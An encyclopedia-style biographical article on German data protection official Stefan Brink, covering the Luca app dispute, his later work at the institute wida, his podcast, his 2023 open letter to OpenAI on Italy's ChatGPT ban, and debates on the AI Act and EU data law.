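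The Chaos Computer Club, Germany's best-known hackers' association, demanded an immediate end to public spending on the Luca app. It pointed out that anyone could create fake accounts in bulk because the phone number check did not work. Luca also supplied key fobs for people without smartphones, and anyone who scanned one could see where its owner had been. The club put Baden-Württemberg's bill at €3.7 million and accused the state of avoiding a proper tender. It preferred the federal Corona-Warn-App, which stored less data and kept it on users' phones. Seventy security experts also judged that Luca's risks outweighed its benefits. Patrick Hennig, managing director of Luca's operator, replied that the app was secure, transparent and voluntary (Schmidtgen, 2021, *Operator of the Luca app defends itself against accusations*).

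Brink's fellow regulators took a position between the two. On 29 April 2021 the Data Protection Conference (DSK) called Luca's basic design viable but demanded further safeguards. Brink's office had written that even an attacker with full access to the systems could not read the data, but the conference warned that a skilled attacker could manipulate the central systems and, in the worst case, decrypt large amounts of data about who had been where. Baden-Württemberg abstained, according to a footnote in the DSK's *Stellungnahme zu Kontaktnachverfolgungssystemen* (2021).

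Brink's argument was good for a single restaurant, because a waiter could no longer copy a guest's phone number from a list. But a successful attack on Luca could have exposed the guests of thousands of restaurants, while a stolen paper list exposes the guests of only one. He also relied on a quick test of Luca more than the method justified. His staff had examined Microsoft 365 only briefly too, but a brief test is a better basis for a warning than for a recommendation. One unexplained flow of data is enough to raise doubts, but finding no serious defect in a few days is weak evidence that a longer search would find none.

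On 31 March 2021 Brink published the opinion, which contained the material for much of this criticism. His office had marked it as containing trade secrets and unfit for publication in that form. He consulted the company and the state government, then released it under the state's freedom of information act, according to LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *Stellungnahme des LfDI zur „Luca-App“ online* (2021). He had asked other authorities to be proactively open in this way. The release came too late to influence the purchase because the government had already awarded the contract based on his recommendation.

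### Explaining data protection

Brink did his public education work under the label "freedom commissioner", with the message that people should decide for themselves who uses their data. On the fiftieth anniversary of the world's first data protection act, which Hesse passed in 1970, he recalled that the Nazi state had identified, classified and murdered people. He argued in LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *50 Jahre Datenschutz* (2020) that no state should ever have total access to its citizens' lives.

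Most of the work was more practical. One of Brink's mottos was that if something is not reasonable, it is not data protection. The most popular of the office's many guides explained data protection to clubs and associations. Almost half the state's population volunteers, and many volunteers were afraid of the GDPR. The office also made short animated films and planned a training centre from 2020. In September 2021, it released an app with its news and guidance, which at first ran only on iPhones (LfDI Baden-Württemberg, 2021).

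In the 2019 report he gave a further reason for this effort, writing that a fundamental right has no future if the people who hold it do not value it. The law firm BRANDI's *Informationen zum Datenschutz* (2021) described reaching citizens as one of his central concerns.

### Departure and succession

In 2022 the GDD, a German data protection association, gave Brink its data protection prize. He left office at the end of that year, after a single term, and moved to wida.

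His successor, the law professor Tobias Keber, did not take over until 1 July 2023, so the authority spent six months without an elected commissioner. The two men knew each other's work and are among the editors of a book series on data, law and digital ethics. Its first volume is Brink, Grimm and colleagues' *Das Recht der Daten im Kontext der Digitalen Ethik*. The BDK, a police detectives' union that had sometimes disagreed with the office's criticism of the police, wished both men well. The union advised police forces to involve the commissioner early in their projects, so that legal doubts would not delay the work.

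## Lawyer, wida director and commentator on AI since 2023

After 2022 Brink became an adviser, editor and commentator. He could no longer order anyone to answer his questions, and had to persuade the companies and ministries he had once supervised.

### wida and its partner

Brink founded wida in January 2023 and is its executive director. The institute studies digitalisation and data protection, takes part in public debate, and advises parliaments, politicians and organisations that process data. In April 2023 it had five staff, according to DataGuard (2023), a Munich company that sells data protection and compliance software.

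DataGuard announced a "strategic collaboration" with wida. The two wanted to develop consulting concepts, teach courses for companies and public authorities, and rethink the role of the data protection officer, an old interest of Brink's. In the announcement, he called it refreshing that DataGuard sold expertise as software, and said that data protection should not be "a bureaucratic burden".

DataGuard described wida as completely independent in its work, but also said the collaboration aimed to win new target groups, which is a sales goal. It did not say whether, or how much, it was paying wida, which would matter to anyone taking wida's advice on compliance software.

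Brink is a lawyer by training and a former judge. A practising lawyer in Germany, a Rechtsanwalt, must be admitted to the bar. Neither the CV from Datenschutzbeauftragter Basel-Stadt nor the IAPP's speaker profile mentions an admission, a law firm or clients. Both list wida as his only post since he left office.

### Commentaries, the GDD and a podcast

German lawyers rely heavily on commentaries, which explain a statute article by article and which courts often cite. Brink co-edits and writes for two standard ones, on data protection and on freedom of information. According to the CV in the 2024 volume by Brink and colleagues, he has done so since his years in Rhineland-Palatinate, so he was publishing interpretations of the law while he enforced it as State Commissioner. He also sits on the academic advisory boards of two privacy journals, *ZD* and *PinG*.

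Brink joined the board of the GDD in 2023, a few months after it gave him its prize. The association's chairman is Rolf Schwartmann, who heads a media law research centre in Cologne. Tobias Keber, Brink's successor in Stuttgart, chaired the GDD's academic advisory board when the 2024 volume came out.

Brink's most regular platform is *Follow the Rechtsstaat*, a *PinG* podcast he presents with the lawyer Niko Härting. (A Rechtsstaat is a state under the rule of law.) The podcast reached episode 195 in autumn 2026 and episode 202 by late November.

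Härting is named as the author of the show notes, which seldom separate the two men's opinions. For example, after the organisation HateAid filed a criminal complaint against Meta and Ray-Ban over their camera glasses in August 2026, Härting (2026) wrote in *Follow the Rechtsstaat Folge 190* that he could see no breach of the law HateAid cited. He mentioned that Brink had written about the subject in the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung, but did not say what Brink had argued.

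Episode 195 is an exception. In two cases, Germany's Federal Court of Justice had asked the European Court of Justice how far the GDPR exempts purely personal or family activities. In one, a woman had forwarded a former friend's private messages to the friend's employer. In the other, a daughter had secretly filmed her mother at home and given the recordings to the police. According to Härting (2026), Brink thought the questions clever, while his co-host found them all too familiar.

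### The letter to OpenAI

At the end of March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, provisionally banned OpenAI from processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there. In April Brink, Schwartmann and Voss called the ban premature in their *Open letter to the US company Open AI*. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, was working on the AI Act for the conservative EPP group and was the Parliament's rapporteur for a planned directive on AI liability.

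The three argued that the supervisory authorities did not yet have a clear picture of OpenAI's products and how they worked, and they objected to a decision without facts. In the German original, *Offener Brief an das US-Unternehmen Open AI als Entwickler des Textroboters ChatGPT*, they wrote that government supervision should not act "ins Blaue hinein", an expression for acting on a guess. The English version has "out of the blue", which sounds like a complaint about surprise. They limited their objection to the present, so they could have supported a prohibition later.

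They opposed a general ban on ChatGPT in Europe because they wanted to fit it into existing law. Companies and public bodies that used it were themselves responsible under data protection law, but could meet that responsibility only if OpenAI told them how the product worked. Brink had found the same problem with Microsoft 365 in schools.

However, one of their premises was that the EU uses a technology because of a democratically legitimised decision in its favour, not because the technology exists. Nobody had made such a decision about ChatGPT, so read literally, the premise meant that ChatGPT should have stayed offline until somebody did. The premise also describes EU law poorly, since companies can launch most software without prior approval and authorities act against breaches afterwards.

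Their demands were more concrete:

- **Training data and parameters.** OpenAI should disclose which data it had trained ChatGPT on, where they came from, and which parameters had been decisive in programming it. Outsiders could then judge the risk of discrimination and manipulation, and people could check the answers and reject them if necessary.
- **Purposes and security.** OpenAI should explain why it processed data, who stored them and how it secured them. The three also asked how far it anonymised or pseudonymised what users typed, since these entries, like search queries, allow deep insights into a person's mind.
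- **Financing.** They wanted to know how the service would pay for itself.
- **Liability.** They saw no convincing answer to the question of who was responsible for false or unlawful results.

The demand for parameters, as the three worded it, was the least useful. In machine learning, parameters are the billions of numbers that a model adjusts during training, and a school or a regulator would learn almost nothing from a list of them. The three probably meant the design choices behind the model. The question about money has proved more relevant. Stiftung Datenschutz's *DatenschutzWoche vom 05. Oktober 2026* (2026) reported that supervisory authorities had issued advice on personalised advertising in ChatGPT.

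They ended by saying that OpenAI should answer soon so that nobody would have to ban its product or fine the company and its users, a threat that none of them could carry out. They set no deadline and asked for the reply to be sent to a GDD email address. OpenAI had no legal duty to reply, nor did the association have to publish any reply it received.

### Was Italy too early?

The Garante objected that OpenAI had not properly informed people about the use of their data, had no legal basis for collecting so much of it for training, gave out false information about people and did not check users' ages. Brink and his co-authors had raised most of these points, but they disagreed with the Garante about what a regulator should do while the company had not explained itself.

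The GDPR requires the company to prove that it complies, as Brink had insisted in the VfB Stuttgart case. The three men themselves said that OpenAI had not disclosed what it did with users' entries or which data it had fed into the system. Such a company is arguably already in breach, so the regulator's lack of information is a reason to act. Brink also knew from the PimEyes case that an authority may get little by only asking questions.

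One argument for the letter is that a stop affects everyone who uses a service, including people whose use harms nobody, and that a court may overturn an order based on guesses. But the Garante's order was provisional, which reduced both risks.

The Garante's order also brought results within about four weeks. ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April 2023, after OpenAI had added information about its data use, a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and an age check that asked users to confirm their age. These changes were modest, and OpenAI still did not publish its training data, but the Garante had obtained some of what Brink and his colleagues were asking for. In December 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million, and the company challenged the fine in court.

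German authorities moved more slowly, with the Data Protection Conference coordinating an inquiry. In TLfDI's *ChatGPT* (2023), a press release of 14 April, Thuringia's commissioner, Lutz Hasse, explained that the authorities would first ask OpenAI about its data sources, its algorithms and any transfer of data to third parties with commercial interests. Hasse called this a requirement of the rule of law and warned against hasty assessments. He did not criticise Italy, but his reasoning was close to Brink's.

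The European supervisory authorities also set up a joint task force, which published only preliminary views in May 2024. It held that a company cannot excuse a GDPR breach by saying that compliance is technically impossible. By then OpenAI had made its Irish subsidiary responsible for European users, which gave the leading role to Ireland's authority, which Brink had criticised when he left Twitter.

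### Data protection as a counter-movement

Brink set out the theory behind his position in a 2024 essay, "Datenschutz als Ausdruck digitaler Freiheit" (data protection as an expression of digital freedom), written with Clarissa Henning, his former personal adviser at the authority. He had already made the argument before the letter, while State Commissioner, in a lecture abstract titled *Digitalisierung und Datenschutz*.

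The essay starts by describing how digitalisation translates the world into data, records more and more of it with sensors, and links the results. A fridge's temperature or a pause in a job interview means little on its own, but linked data can reveal things about people that they do not know themselves. Companies can use this knowledge to predict and steer behaviour while the people concerned believe they are choosing freely.

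Brink and Henning nevertheless reject the idea that digitalisation is a flood that simply happens to people. They follow the sociologist Armin Nassehi, who holds that a technology takes hold only if it answers a problem society already has. They also adopt the writer Michael Seemann's view that every period of change combines a movement with a counter-movement. After the invention of printing, for instance, readers had to learn to read critically. Brink and Henning see the recording of all areas of life as the present movement and data protection as the counter-movement, which they think has already begun.

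It is meant to move power from companies and governments back to individuals. Brink and Henning rely above all on transparency, because someone who decides based on half-truths has not really decided for herself. They also want privacy-friendly default settings, compensation for people whose rights are violated, and offline alternatives to digital services. They want society to ask whether new technology is necessary and desirable and then to shape it, not to prevent it.

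The essay's emphasis on transparency is its weak part. Earlier, the two describe people as overwhelmed by information and resigned to having no influence, and more information may well make this worse. Default settings are a better remedy because they also protect people who never read a privacy notice. It is also unclear what should follow if well-informed people still prefer a convenient free service. By the essay's own standard they have decided for themselves, although the two plainly dislike the result.

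The letter to OpenAI mostly fits this theory, since Brink wanted an explanation before a prohibition and wanted to bring the product under existing rules. The two texts differ on who decides. In the essay, data protection is a task for state and society, but its purpose is to let each person control what others know about her. In the letter, the decision about a technology belongs to the democratic community.

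Neither text offers much to people who have never opened ChatGPT but whose names and writings are in its training data, because they made no choice that better information could improve. The three asked OpenAI where the data came from, but not how such people could have their own data corrected or deleted. The Garante required OpenAI to provide a way to do this before ChatGPT could return, and on this point it was closer to the essay's idea of self-determination than Brink's own letter was.

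### The AI Act and who enforces it

BayLDA's *Künstliche Intelligenz*, a guide from Bavaria's authority for private companies, notes that the AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act met some of the letter's demands. Since August 2025, providers of new general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of the content they used for training. They must also keep technical documentation, including the main design choices, for the European Commission's AI Office.

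Liability law has changed less. The Commission withdrew the directive Voss had been working on. A new product liability directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, covers software. But it deals with injury, damaged property and lost data, so it does not help someone if a chatbot spreads a falsehood about them.

The German debate was about who should supervise AI. In 2024 the Data Protection Conference proposed its own members, who already had experience with AI systems that process personal data and were independent of ministers. The federal government preferred the Federal Network Agency as the main market surveillance authority. The advantage is that companies can get a single answer from a federal body. For AI in sensitive areas such as policing, the AI Act requires either a data protection authority or a body with comparable independence.

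The data protection authorities remain responsible for personal data whatever the choice, because the GDPR still applies when an AI system processes them. A company may therefore have to deal with both authorities. Brink's letter predates this dispute, and the show notes of his podcast from August to November 2026 do not give his preference. He had come closest to the question in 2017, when he defended the data protection authorities' right to inspect doctors and lawyers.

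Moritz Hennemann, Federal Commissioner since 1 October 2026, has already come into conflict with the government. dpa-AFX's *Datenschutzbeauftragter* (2026) reported that two government bills worried him and that he thought AI needed limits too. In *Follow the Rechtsstaat Folge 196*, Härting (2026) welcomed the signs of continuity in Hennemann's first statements.

### Simplifying EU data law

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the "Digital Omnibus", a package that would amend several digital laws. One part would change the GDPR, for example by making it easier to justify using personal data for AI. The other would amend the AI Act, among other things by extending relief for small firms to somewhat larger ones, according to DFN's *Infobrief Recht 2 2026* (2026), a newsletter from Germany's research network.

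The German consumer federation (vzbv) criticized the package in *Digitaler Omnibus* (2025), whose subtitle refers to missed goals and weakened rights. In *Reform der Regulierung für Wettbewerbsfähigkeit und digitale Souveränität*, Koch and Weck (2026) welcomed the aim of simpler rules but thought such gradual changes were too small to make Europe competitive.

Brink spoke at a 2025 IAPP congress on how to make simplification workable. In 2026 he published an article on the Omnibus with the jurist Peter Schantz. Härting (2026), in *Follow the Rechtsstaat Folge 191*, introduced the article under the heading "Die Revolution ist abgesagt" (the revolution is off) and called the Omnibus package anything but revolutionary. This judgement is about the size of the reform, so both people who wanted far-reaching deregulation and people who had feared for the GDPR could agree with it.

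The two hosts also discussed whether data protection is a competitive disadvantage. In an ifo Institute survey of more than 5,000 German companies, half named bureaucracy and regulation as Germany's biggest problem as a business location, while 27 percent named energy costs and 22 percent labour costs. Data protection was only one part of the regulation category, so the survey cannot show how many companies had the GDPR in mind. The hosts contrasted the survey with the work of Plattform Privatheit, a research group that disputes that less data protection would produce more innovation.

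Brink studied for Deutsches Kinderhilfswerk, a children's charity, whether companies may use children's biometric data, such as their faces, to train AI or make automated decisions. He found considerable gaps in protection and proposed an EU regulation to protect and empower children in the digital world. The European Commission is planning its own law, the "EU KIDS Act", which was open for comment until early December 2026. According to *Follow the Rechtsstaat Folge 200* (Härting, 2026), it would ban social media accounts for children under 13 and require safer design from platforms, games and AI chatbots. These measures alone would not settle what companies may do with pictures of children's faces that they already have.

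In late November Brink turned to "hyperpersonalisation", the tailoring of digital services to a single user. In *Follow the Rechtsstaat Folge 202* (Härting, 2026), he asked whether wearable devices and AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, need new rules. The hosts then discussed whether the phenomenon was new.
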